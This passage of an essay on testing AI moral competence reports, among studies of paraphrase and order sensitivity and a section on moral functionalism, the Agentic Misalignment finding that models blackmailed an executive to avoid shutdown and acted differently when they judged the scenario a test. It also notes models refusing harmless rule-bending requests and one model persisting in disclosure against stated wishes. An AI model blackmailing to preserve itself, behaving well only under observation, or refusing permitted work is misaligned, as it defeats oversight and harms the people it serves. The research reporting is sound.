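None of this was visible when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities across severity levels and orders. Four of the five models then passed both the lenient test and the test that allowed several rankings, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. The researchers regard this as an artefact, because the averaged rankings matched none of those from the individual sets. A user normally asks a question once, in one order, and gets the biased answer, even if averaging over the two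 orders would cancel a bias towards the first or second option and reveal the model's real preference.

Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have made the models' choices more coherent. Passing the test would not have shown moral competence either, because a system that always chose the act described in the longer sentence as the worse one would have a perfectly transitive ranking that had nothing to do with morality.

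*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* applies a similar idea to models acting as agents, whose actions may not match their moral judgments. It sets out four conditions that a system should meet whatever moral view it acts on. In the table, p is the proportion of runs in which the model takes a given action.

| Condition | Requirement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording a case without changing any relevant fact does not change the choice | 1 minus a scaled measure of how much p varies between paraphrases |
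| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, p moves in one direction or stays the same | Net change in p divided by its total movement |
| Decisiveness | The model does not act in about half of identical runs and hold back in the rest | 1 minus 4 times the average of p(1 − p) |
| Pareto viability | If everyone affected prefers an option and those in charge permit it, the model chooses it | 2c − 1, where c is the proportion of correct choices |

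The first two scores also include a correction for random noise. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, so a zero on any condition makes the overall score zero.

The researchers tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In the first, the model monitored an industrial site and had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without the required approval. In the second, it worked in technical support and could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it helped new users of a financial service and could either answer a question about data policy or just give a link. The researchers varied each job across five paraphrases and five levels of stakes.

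No model met all four conditions in all three jobs, and average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Paraphrasing alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by 99 percentage points, the largest such change, and eight of the nine models had a swing of more than 50 points in at least one case. Doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak but 0.21 on the data policy.

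Other failures came from inflexibility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently favoured openness about the data policy, and kept giving details even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online.

Large changes under paraphrase are strong evidence against competence in these settings, because no moral view makes the phrasing of an instruction that important. A high score is much weaker evidence of competence. Several smaller models scored almost perfectly on the leak by doing what the engineer asked at every level of stakes. Their behaviour was stable and decisive, and it counted as monotonic, but the danger to a nearby school should arguably have made some difference to what they did. Three scripted jobs are also a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge.

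### Lazar's and May's assessments

Lazar, who draws on his own group's research, thinks current models are much closer to some aspects of moral competence than most people believe. He calls reasoning well about a single case "local" competence and considers it solved or solvable, at least for written cases. He also thinks models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

He is less positive about "global" competence, which requires a model's judgements to fit together. His group wrote series of seven statements that got steadily better or worse in one respect, and compared each statement with unrelated ones. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as it improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had not been further trained to be an assistant.

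Another of his group's studies resembles the lie test. Models received some requests for help in getting round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, where helping would harm nobody, and others that they had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok agreed to help with many of both, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar blames the models' later training rather than a lack of ability. Even so, some of the models' responses depended little on whether a rule deserved obedience, which is a morally relevant feature.

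May, who doubts that current systems are morally competent, told UAB Reporter that people who speak of models' "moral expertise" assume a capacity that nobody yet has tests for. The lack of a good test is a reason to suspend judgement, but it isn't evidence that the capacity is missing. His view is better supported by the finding that models' answers can change with order and paraphrase, since a competent answer should not depend on either.

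The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The evidence for Lazar's optimism comes mostly from how models analyse individual cases, and that evidence is good. Moral competence as defined here also requires answers to change when the relevant facts change, and only then. The results on this requirement are mixed at best.

### The answer-key problem

Marking a moral test requires a moral standard. The sperm-donation case works only if the testers are right that it differs from incest in morally relevant ways, and someone who thinks any mixing of generations in reproduction is wrong would mark the same answers differently. Experts' criteria and readers' preferences also reflect moral views.

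Snoswell and colleagues argue that, except in extreme cases, there is no definitive answer key. Reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and combining their views doesn't help, because majority answers can contradict each other. Suppose three physicians agree to hold a psychiatric patient if and only if the patient is both dangerous and unable to make decisions. The first thinks both conditions are met, the second thinks the patient is only dangerous, and the third thinks the patient is only unable to decide. Two of the three then say the patient is dangerous and two say the patient is unable to decide, but two oppose the hold. A model that matched the majority on every question would break the rule the physicians had agreed on.

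One proposal is to test whether a model is reasonable, which is what we normally ask of people whose moral views differ from ours. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes.

When a test scores reasons rather than verdicts, a model no longer loses marks for taking a defensible minority position, and testers can learn from dilemmas that divide experts. Consistency also makes a system more predictable, so people can work with it even when they disagree with it.

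But these tests still need a moral standard. A system that always ignored the interests of foreigners could be consistent and give tidy reasons for its verdicts. To fail it, testers must judge that its verdicts are outside the acceptable range, which is itself a moral judgement. Deciding which cases are morally similar also takes moral judgement, as the example of Sam's Tuesdays shows. In Stanford's class notes *Moral evaluations*, a student asks how to define a "culturally acceptable range of responses" and what to do when people disagree about it. There is no neutral answer. In a society that accepted slavery, a range based on common opinion would have included defences of it and might have excluded calls for abolition.

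A wider range of acceptable verdicts also makes the test easier to pass. If both holding and discharging the psychiatric patient are acceptable, a system that tosses a coin will always give an acceptable verdict. Most of the evidence then has to come from the system's consistency and its justifications. Snoswell and colleagues say a justification should be persuasive and should also give the reasons that actually led the model to its verdict. None of the 69 papers they surveyed tested for that.

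## From test answers to a stable capacity

According to step 2 of the argument, models give good answers because they have the capacity to respond to morally relevant considerations. Even a functionalist, who thinks a moral agent needs only the right organisation, can doubt that current models have this capacity, since something else might be producing the answers.

### The lookup table and the size of the universe

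The extreme case is an imaginary machine in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Its programmers have written out every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types out the next line. After each further reply, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. If someone asks whether to hold a suicidal patient against her will, the machine may give a wise answer, but the wisdom is the programmer's.

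Block estimates that an hour-long test would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He doesn't think this matters, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be possible.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees that the machine is conceivable but argues that a real test can rule it out. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. If a judge picks k conversations at random, the chance that the machine replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that keeps passing therefore almost certainly has a general ability to reply sensibly, including in conversations nobody has tried.

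A lookup table needs enormous storage to have such an ability. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the number of possible conversations roughly doubles with every character. Shieber generously assumes that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. Even a table of that size could not cover conversations longer than about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

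Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, put the limit at about 37 seconds. It falls to about 27 seconds if we account for the time signals take to cross such a huge machine. If a region's storage capacity depends on its surface area rather than its volume, as work in quantum gravity suggests, the limit is about 18 seconds.

Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails, not that passing a Turing test is enough for intelligence. But his reasoning also applies to language models. A model is vastly smaller than the universe, so if it answers well across an open-ended range of questions, it can't be looking up all the answers. Its training must have compressed the data into something that works for new questions too.

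But the compressed version may depend on the wrong features. The rule "condemn anything described as stealing" takes up almost no space and gives good verdicts on many new cases. It fails only in unusual ones, such as when a parent is described as stealing a look at a sleeping child.

Block suggested that a practical version of his machine could combine a fairly small table with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA could pick out the word "father" and ask what else came to mind about the user's father. Shieber's storage limit does not rule out such a machine. Language models are far more sophisticated than ELIZA, but the limit doesn't show whether their answers depend on what makes an act wrong or on features that usually accompany wrongness.

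### Questions the model has seen before

Shieber's calculation also assumes that the judge picks questions at random from all possible questions and does not reveal them in advance. Many moral tests meet neither condition. The answers to a fixed, published test of 1,000 yes-or-no dilemmas take up 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 typed characters, so a model with billions of weights has room for a lookup table of them.

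Shieber describes a similar problem with software demonstrations, the "cooked demo". If the demonstrator asks only questions she knows the program can handle, the conversation looks impressive but is no evidence of how the program would handle others. This can happen unintentionally with moral tests, because the trolley problem and other standard cases are probably in the models' training data, an overlap researchers call "contamination".

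Contamination weakens the evidence from a pass because a system that only remembers the standard answer is about as likely to give it as one that understands the case. But contamination does not show that the model is incompetent, just as having read about the trolley problem does not show that a moral philosopher can't think about it.

Testers can see how much memory contributes to a model's score by writing new cases that match the old ones in subject and difficulty, then comparing the scores. They can also use cases written after the model's training data was collected. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used Reddit posts from January to March 2025 partly for this reason. The models' training data was less likely to include those posts, but it probably included similar ones, because people have long asked strangers online to judge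 their family disputes.

### Wording, order and format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from the forum *Am I the Asshole?*, where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They had a language model rewrite the posts in 11 ways meant to preserve the conflict. Four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then assessed who was at fault. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

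Small edits, such as changing the weather or the time of day, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That may be little more than random variation, because the models' verdicts changed in 4% to 13% of cases when the researchers asked the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view and without the forum's usual language changed 24.3% of the verdicts.

The format of the question mattered even more. In a smaller sample, the researchers kept the story the same but changed where the instructions appeared and whether the model gave its explanation before or after its verdict. The verdicts agreed across these formats only 67.6% of the time.

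Some of these changes are less serious than they look. A switch from blaming the other person to blaming nobody counts as a changed verdict, even though the narrator is innocent either way. Point of view can also be a relevant clue, because readers have some reason to distrust a narrator who is defending himself. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several features of a situation that shift human moral judgements, including how emotionally striking it is and how closely the people in it are related. Some of these are arguably relevant, since parents have duties to their own children that they don't have to strangers. But the position of the instructions is not a feature of the situation.

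Wasson and colleagues found that models' rankings of wrongs often changed with the order of the options. They note that human moral choices can also reverse with order and framing. It would therefore be unfair to demand perfect stability from a model. Still, to the extent that a verdict depends on the format, it is not a response to the moral considerations.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up.

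Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate such effects from a model's underlying view, using 20 dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million trials. Suppose a model has to say whether it approves of sacrificing one person to save five and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes this. If it has a settled view, it should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

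Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the sacrifice when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the sacrifice when "no" is. Huang then calculates two quantities, each of which can range from −1 to 1:

- z = p₊ + p₋ − 1, the model's stance on the sacrifice
- b = p₊ − p₋, its bias towards answering "yes"

If a model endorses the sacrifice 90% of the time in the first form and 50% of the time in the second, both z and b are 0.4. The model's tendency to favour the sacrifice is then only as strong as its tendency to say "yes".

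Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, had a bias of −0.91, so it tended to say "no" both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. Huang also changed which option came first, and attributed −0.70 of this bias to the word and −0.21 to its position. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on the simple comparison, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model had a bias of +0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question.

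Huang's other results are more favourable to the models. The models also rated each course of action on numerical scales, with different wordings, and their stance on a dilemma typically varied by only about 0.14 between equivalent versions. In another experiment, the models stated their decisions in their own words and a separate model classified them. These decisions correlated strongly with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). The models seem to have had fairly stable views on these dilemmas, which the yes-or-no format obscured.

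This is good evidence that some of the apparent instability comes from the tests, but weaker evidence of moral competence, because a stable view can be based on the wrong features.

Other recent results on rewording are also encouraging. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families each gave the same verdict on both wordings of a case in at least nine of ten pairs. With so few pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Changing the demographic details of the people in a case had a larger effect on some models. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of ten sets of cases when it answered immediately, and in one of ten when it reasoned first.

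Training can also make a model more consistent without improving its judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it had helped to assess. After training, reversing the options in highly ambiguous cases changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But on a separate test that told each conflict from both sides, the model sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. In those cases, its verdict depended on who was telling the story rather than on what happened.

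Four well-chosen examples in the prompt worked better than the training. With those examples, the original model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time when the options were reversed, and sided with both narrators in 26.8% of cases. Arbitrary examples also made it less sensitive to the order of the options, but did not stop it from siding with both narrators. A model can therefore become robust to one kind of irrelevant change while remaining sensitive to another, so testers need to check more than one.

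### Recognising a test

A system may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Many moral test cases are easy to recognise because they combine a short story about strangers, a stark choice and a request for a verdict. If developers mostly reward good moral answers to prompts of this kind, a system could learn to answer them more carefully than other prompts, even without any intention to deceive. Its scores would then be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

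Testers can look for such a difference by putting the same moral problem into an ordinary task, such as drafting an email to a customer. If the system does worse there, it may have failed to notice the problem, or it may have noticed and done the wrong thing anyway, like the driver who knows the speed limit but speeds on a road without cameras.

### Judging and acting

MINT Research Lab, a group at Johns Hopkins University, describes this as a gap between knowing and doing. A model may reason well about morality when asked, but fail to notice what matters when acting in an unfamiliar setting. Wasson and colleagues cite some evidence of a gap even between what models say about themselves and how they judge cases. In that research, models' self-reported values did not predict their later judgements.

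*Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), tested whether models acting as agents would harm their own company if it threatened to replace them or if its plans conflicted with their assigned goals. In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. Some models blackmailed him after acknowledging in their written reasoning that it was unethical.

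The scenario was contrived and left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 also used blackmail much less often when it reasoned that the situation was a test than when it reasoned that the situation was real. These models are now old, so their blackmail rates are not a guide to current systems.

Later models differ widely in which requests they carry out. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 scenarios by Benedict Brady. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would violate a duty-based principle, while Grok 4.2 carried out many requests that other models refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behaviour most when its instructions told it to favour either duties or good outcomes. Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4 scored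 all the responses, so the results may partly reflect the scoring models' own moral leanings.

We can't infer moral competence directly from these figures. Grok may recognise that leaking customer data is wrong and do it anyway because the user asked. Claude may refuse because it reacts to the word "confidential", in which case it might also refuse to pass the data to an auditor who is entitled to it.

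Block distinguishes a disposition from a capacity. An intelligent being that believed it was safer to look stupid would not be disposed to answer sensibly, but it would still have the capacity to do so. Similarly, a system that blackmails someone may be able to recognise that blackmail is wrong, and why, but be more strongly moved by another goal. Such a system would have at least what Lazar calls analytical competence, but would lack practical competence.

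Humans also act against their own moral judgement. A man who has promised his family that he will stop drinking may believe he should refuse the next glass, and drink it anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will. We don't usually conclude that he fails to understand promises, partly because his judgement affects other things he does. He may avoid the pub, pour away the whisky and apologise the next morning.

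Novelli's *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* gives a contrasting example from the psychologist Robert Hare's work on psychopaths. A prisoner said how much he cared about his overworked mother and promised to make life easier for her. When asked about the money he had stolen from her, he said he still had some hidden and looked forward to partying with it. Novelli takes such remarks to show that psychopaths imitate moral language without using it competently. Unlike the drinker's judgement, the prisoner's concern for his mother seems not to have influenced his plans.

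To find out which example a model resembles more closely, researchers could vary the moral stakes while keeping its incentives the same. In the blackmail scenario, they could keep the threat of a shutdown the same but change how much the blackmail would harm the executive's family. If the model blackmails less often as the harm increases, the harm has some influence on its decisions, even when it still chooses blackmail. If the rate stays the same, there is no sign that the model's disapproval of blackmail affects its actions. Researchers could also ask the model about the ethics of its options before it acts. If that alone stops the blackmail, the most likely explanation is that the model had not considered the moral problem until it was asked.

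MINT Research Lab remarks that it is easier to show incompetence than to prove competence. This is plausible when a model is trying to give the right verdict but changes its answer when the options are reordered. Bad conduct is harder to interpret because it may be due to motivation rather than incompetence. However, we would have little reason to regard a system as a moral agent if its moral judgements never influenced its actions.

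### Evidence from inside the model

Better tests can make some explanations of a model's answers less likely, but researchers can also look for the explanation inside the network. One method is activation patching, a form of causal intervention included in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Researchers copy part of the network's internal activity from one run into another and see how the output changes.

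The story of Sam's lie to his wife shows how this could work for a moral judgement. Researchers would begin with many pairs of stories, one in which a lie benefits the person deceived and one in which it harms her, and look for a pattern of activity in the model that distinguishes the two. They would then run the model on the story in which Sam is planning a surprise party, but replace that pattern with the one from the story in which he gambles away the couple's savings. If the model's verdict depends on whether the lie benefits Sam's wife, it should now rate the lie as much more wrong, although the text still describes a party. As a control, the researchers would also swap the patterns for Monday and Tuesday, which should make no difference.

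A changed verdict alone would not be conclusive, because activity late in the network's processing may already encode the answer, and the researchers might just have copied "very wrong" from one run to another. To rule this out, they could check whether the same pattern appears when the model reads the story without having to judge it, and whether altering the pattern changes related answers, such as whether Sam's wife will be pleased when she learns the truth. An unchanged verdict would not show that the model ignores her interests, because the network might represent them in more than one place.

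The results would also be harder to assess than those of the Othello experiment. Fixed rules determine whether an Othello move is legal, but researchers have to decide for themselves how much a benefit to Sam's wife should excuse his lie.

If such experiments succeeded across a wide range of moral considerations, they would support step 2 much more directly than good answers do, because they would show that certain facts in a story produce an internal state that changes the verdict in the appropriate way. Researchers could then check whether the same state affects what the model does as an agent.

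These discoveries would all be about functional roles, meaning what causes an internal state and what that state causes. They would leave step 3 open, since someone who believes that a moral agent must be conscious could accept them all.

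## Functionalism about moral properties

Philosophers also use functional roles to explain what moral words mean. In the 1990s, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed moral functionalism, the view that words such as "right" and "fair" get their meanings from their place in everyday moral thinking. The theory is about properties of acts, such as rightness, and leaves open what it takes to be a moral agent.

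### From folk psychology to folk morality

Jackson and Pettit modelled their view on a theory about mental words. Anyone who can use the words "pain", "belief" and "desire" knows many commonplaces about these states, such as that injuries cause pain, that people in pain want it to stop, and that someone who wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge tends to go to the fridge. Philosophers call these commonplaces together folk psychology. Analytical functionalists about mental states hold that the commonplaces define the words, so a child can know what "pain" means without knowing anything about nerves.

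In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) give the same kind of account of moral words. Here the defining theory is folk morality, whose three kinds of clause state people's ordinary beliefs about which acts are right, how to reason about right and wrong, and how moral opinions affect behaviour.

Input clauses go from descriptive facts, which we can state without moral words, to moral claims, as in "Killing is typically wrong." Internal clauses connect moral claims with one another, as in "The best available option is always permissible." Output clauses go from moral judgement to motivation and action, as in "People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians."

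People disagree about the details. Many think we are obliged to do whatever is best, while others think this is sometimes too demanding. Some philosophers hold that anyone who believes she ought to do something must feel some inclination to do it, and others say only that people often act on such beliefs. Jackson and Pettit can leave these disputes open because they need only the claim that folk morality has clauses of all three kinds, which they regard as obvious.

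### Defining "right"

Explaining "right" partly in terms of "fair", and "fair" partly in terms of "right", seems circular, because someone who understands neither word will learn nothing. Jackson and Pettit avoid this by defining all the moral words at once, using a method that the philosopher David Lewis developed for defining the terms of scientific theories.

A toy theory with two moral terms shows how the method works. Suppose that the folk morality of a small village has only three clauses:

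1. Sharing bread equally among people who did equal work is fair. (input)
2. Whatever is fair is right. (internal)
3. People who believe that an act is right tend to do it. (output)

We first join the clauses into one long sentence and turn the moral words into names of properties. The result is "Sharing bread equally among people who did equal work has fairness, and whatever has fairness has rightness, and people who believe that an act has rightness tend to do it."

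Next we replace each moral term with a variable, putting x₁ for "rightness" and x₂ for "fairness" wherever they occur. Call the result T(x₁, x₂):

*Sharing bread equally among people who did equal work has x₂, and whatever has x₂ has x₁, and people who believe that an act has x₁ tend to do it.*

This is not yet true or false, just as "x is taller than y" is neither until we say who x and y are. To turn it into a claim, we say that there are two properties that fit:

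∃x₁ ∃x₂ T(x₁, x₂)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". Philosophers call such a claim a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who first used the technique. Finally, we define "right" by the place that the word had in the theory:

y is right if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ [y has x₁ and T(x₁, x₂)]

In other words, an act is right if it has the property that fills the "right" place. The definition of "fair" is the same except that y must have x₂. Neither definition is circular, because no moral word appears after "if and only if".

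Which properties fit depends on the village. Suppose the villagers object to a way of sharing bread only when the shares don't match the work each person did, and they tend to do things they believe nobody would object to. Then x₂ could be the property of giving shares in proportion to work, and x₁ the property of being an act nobody would object to. All three clauses would be true. Returning a borrowed ladder would then be right if nobody objected to it, even though it doesn't involve sharing anything.

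But the toy theory is too short to pick out just one pair of properties. The property of being an act nobody would object to could fill *both* places, and the three clauses would still be true. We could rule this out by adding a clause that returning a ladder is right but neither fair nor unfair. Real folk morality has far more clauses, and each one excludes some candidates.

In a review of Jackson and Pettit's original paper, van Roojen (1995) reports that they define each moral property as the *unique* property that fits its place in folk morality, and wonders whether there is always exactly one. Williamson (2001) raises the same difficulty in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*: if folk morality demands so little that some set of properties is guaranteed to fit, several sets may fit.

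### The role and the property that fills it

The definition gives the role of rightness but doesn't identify the property that fills it. Similarly, someone can understand the phrase "the person who wrote this anonymous letter" without knowing who the writer is. Moral words name the property that fills the role, not the role itself. In the village, the property of being an act to which nobody would object fills the role of rightness, so "right" names that property there.

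Jackson drew the distinction in his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*. In a passage quoted in Robinson's *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, he treats it as a priori (knowable without investigating the world) that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays the rightness role. Which property plays that role is a posteriori, so we have to find out. The first claim is also analytic, or true in virtue of meaning, so anyone who denies it fails to understand the words.

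Utilitarians and Kantians can therefore mean the same thing by "right" while disagreeing about which property fills the role. A utilitarian might propose maximising expected happiness, and a Kantian acting on a principle that everyone could adopt. We would decide between them by checking how well each fits the clauses that define that role.

Jackson and Pettit point out that moral philosophers already argue this way. Critics of utilitarianism say it allows punishing innocent people, which conflicts with an input clause. They also say it requires us to do what is best however great the sacrifice, which conflicts with an internal clause accepted by those who think we may sometimes do less. And they say nobody could live up to it, which concerns the link between judgement and action. Utilitarians reply that these conflicts disappear on reflection, or that evolution explains why we have the intuitions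 behind them.

Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians were right about every case, they would have nothing left to prove. Moral functionalism explains why: the utilitarians would have found the property that fits the clauses that give "right" its meaning. This is good evidence that the clauses matter to moral argument, but weaker evidence that they fix the meanings of moral words, because a philosopher who thinks "right" gets its meaning in some other way could still use the same clauses as evidence of which acts are right.

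### Mature folk morality

Current folk morality can't supply the definition because parts of it contradict each other. Someone may believe that the act that saves the most lives is always right, and also that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a boxcar that would kill five others. No property can satisfy both beliefs. If the definition included both, the Ramsey sentence would be false, and no act would ever be right.

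Current opinion may also be mistaken. If the meaning of "right" depended on what people currently believe, an abolitionist in a society that accepted slavery might be misusing the word rather than disagreeing with her neighbours.

Jackson and Pettit therefore base the definition on *mature* folk morality. In his book, Jackson describes this as the theory that people will reach after debate and critical reflection, or would reach if they continued and survived long enough. His model is John Rawls's account of moral reasoning, in which we adjust our general principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit together. The person with conflicting beliefs about the boxcar might decide that the number of lives saved is not all that matters, or that pushing the man is right after all. We cannot yet write down the final theory, so we don't know the full role of rightness or what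 fills it.

This proposal works best if everyone would end up with the same theory. Jackson hopes and believes that they would. If not, he says, we should speak of what is right *for* a moral community, meaning a group whose members would converge. Jackson and Pettit later added that different groups' theories might be similar enough for people to really disagree on many questions, though on others they would only be using words differently.

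Robinson finds this hard to accept. In one of his examples, one person says that assisted voluntary euthanasia is always wrong because life is sacrosanct, and another says that it is often right because it respects autonomy and reduces suffering. They seem to disagree even if no amount of reflection would lead them to agree. On Jackson's fallback view, however, they might just mean different things by "right", and nobody can now tell which moral disputes involve such a difference in meaning.

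Jackson and Pettit reply that every theory of moral language has to leave open whether two people mean the same thing. Whether the Croatian phrase "moralno dobro" means the same as "morally good" is an empirical question, and so is whether two English speakers mean the same by "right". This is a fair reply to the charge that moral functionalism has a special problem with shared meaning, but it does little to reassure someone who is certain that the dispute over euthanasia is real.

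Jackson would also need to say what counts as *good* reflection, because future people might reach agreement through self-interest or bad analogies, and we would then have no reason to defer to them. Yablo observes in *Red, Bitter, Best* that words such as "careful" and "reasonable" are evaluative too, so Jackson would need a descriptive account of them as well.

### The case for moral functionalism

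One of the main reasons for the view is that moral facts depend on descriptive ones. If one theft deserves punishment and another doesn't, the two must differ in some other way. Perhaps one thief was starving. Two acts that are alike in every descriptive respect cannot differ morally. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience, and nearly all of them accept it in ethics.

If "right" names a descriptive property, the explanation is simple. Two acts that share all their descriptive properties must share that one too, so either both are right or neither is.

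In a reply to van Roojen, Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, also use supervenience to argue that moral properties are descriptive. By "descriptive" they mean what we can express once we remove moral and other evaluative words from the language. They start from a principle about possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be:

(S) If two possible worlds are exactly alike descriptively, they are exactly alike ethically.

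Let E be any moral claim, such as "Some lies are permissible". Suppose that D₁ is a complete description, in descriptive words, of the first possible world in which E is true, D₂ of the second, and so on for every such world. Let D be the claim "D₁ or D₂ or …".

If E is true, then D is true, because the world must be one of those described. If D is true, the world matches one of those descriptions exactly, so by (S) it must be ethically identical to a world where E is true, and E is true in it as well. E and D are therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds, although nobody could ever write D down.

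Jackson and Pettit don't claim that this proves that moral properties are descriptive properties. Some philosophers say that being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular one are different properties, even though no triangle could have one without the other. Jackson and Pettit reply that the concepts differ but the property is the same. If that is right, the argument makes a strong case that moral properties are descriptive. But it would support any theory on which they are, including one that has nothing to do with folk morality, so the functional definition needs separate support, such as the way philosophers argue about utilitarianism.

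A second attraction of the view is that it gives moral facts a place in the natural world. In the early twentieth century, G. E. Moore held that goodness is a property we can't express in non-moral words. It is hard to see what such a property would be, or how anyone could learn which acts have it. If the property that fills the "right" place is something like promoting happiness, we can investigate it as we investigate other facts about people. Jackson and Pettit insist only that we can describe the properties that fill these places without moral words, and they leave open whether the natural sciences study them.

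This account also makes it less mysterious how children learn the meaning of "right". Parents teach all three kinds of clause when they point out examples of right and wrong acts, show their children how to reason about such acts, and teach them how to respond.

The view also allows moral judgements to be true. In their original paper, *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation*, Jackson and Pettit take "this is right" to express a belief, rather than only a feeling or a desire. The belief is subject to evidence and logic like any other, and it is true if the act has the property that fills the "right" place.

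If moral judgements are beliefs, it is unclear why they move people to act. Someone could work out that giving to charity has the property that fills the place of "right" and feel no inclination to give. As van Roojen explains, Jackson and Pettit answer by distinguishing two ways of having the same moral belief. In the first, which is intellectual, a person understands the definition and concludes that giving to charity fits it. The second consists in being disposed to reason and act as the clauses describe, for instance by treating similar cases alike and preferring right options to wrong ones. Motivation is part of having the belief only in the second way.

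Moral functionalism does not guarantee that any act is right. If no properties fit the Ramsey sentence for mature folk morality, every claim that an act is right is false. A philosopher could accept the functionalist definition of rightness and still reach that conclusion. For example, they might hold that a property counts as rightness only if everyone who believes an act has it wants the act done, and that no property meets this condition.

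Jackson and Pettit prefer a less demanding theory, in which a property can count as rightness if it fits the clauses nearly enough. They compare this to how scientists responded to the discovery that atoms can be split. Being unsplittable had been part of the definition of an atom, but scientists relaxed the definition rather than conclude that there were no atoms.

Functionalists also argue that moral words are too useful to be empty. People who live together have to settle competing claims, and describing their options as fair or wrong helps them do so. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these words helped without marking any real difference between acts. This is a good reason to think that moral words mark such differences, but a weaker reason to think that a single property fills each role, because people could cooperate quite well even if different communities used the words in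 slightly different ways.

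## Zangwill's objection to moral functionalism

Zangwill (2000), in *Against analytic moral functionalism*, objects that some people with appalling moral views understand moral words perfectly well. If everyday moral beliefs fixed the meanings of those words, it seems that anyone who rejected the beliefs would have to misunderstand the words. His target is the input clauses, which go from descriptive facts to moral claims. He argues that these clauses are substantive opinions about what matters morally, not analytic truths, and that nobody can know whether they are true just by understanding them.

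### Göring's loyalty

Zangwill's example is Hermann Göring, the head of the Nazi air force. Göring was loyal to a sub-class of humankind and rejected the claim that all human beings have equal moral standing. According to Zangwill, this was a moral mistake, not a conceptual confusion.

We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. If analytic moral functionalism is true, the input clauses of folk morality are analytic.
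2. Anyone who rejects an analytic claim is conceptually confused.
3. Göring rejected the claim that all human beings have equal moral standing, and he was not conceptually confused.
4. So that claim is not analytic. It is a substantive moral claim.
5. The input clauses that Jackson and Pettit offer are substantive in the same way.
6. So the input clauses are not analytic, and analytic moral functionalism is false.

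If a man says that his married brother is a bachelor, we wonder whether he knows what "bachelor" means. We don't usually wonder this about the words of a racist who says that foreigners count for less. He may talk fluently about duty and betrayal, and we would argue with him rather than explain what his words mean.

A passage quoted in Lange's *Partiality and Meaning* (2024) helps to explain why loyalty is such a good example. In it, Zangwill observes that ethical theorists happily accept special concern for friends, family and community, but overlook the problem of where it might end. He mentions colleagues, countrymen, fellow believers and our own species, and asks "which loyalties are okay and which are not?" He calls this a fundamental moral question. Göring's answer was monstrous, but anyone who favours their own children over strangers also has to answer the question.

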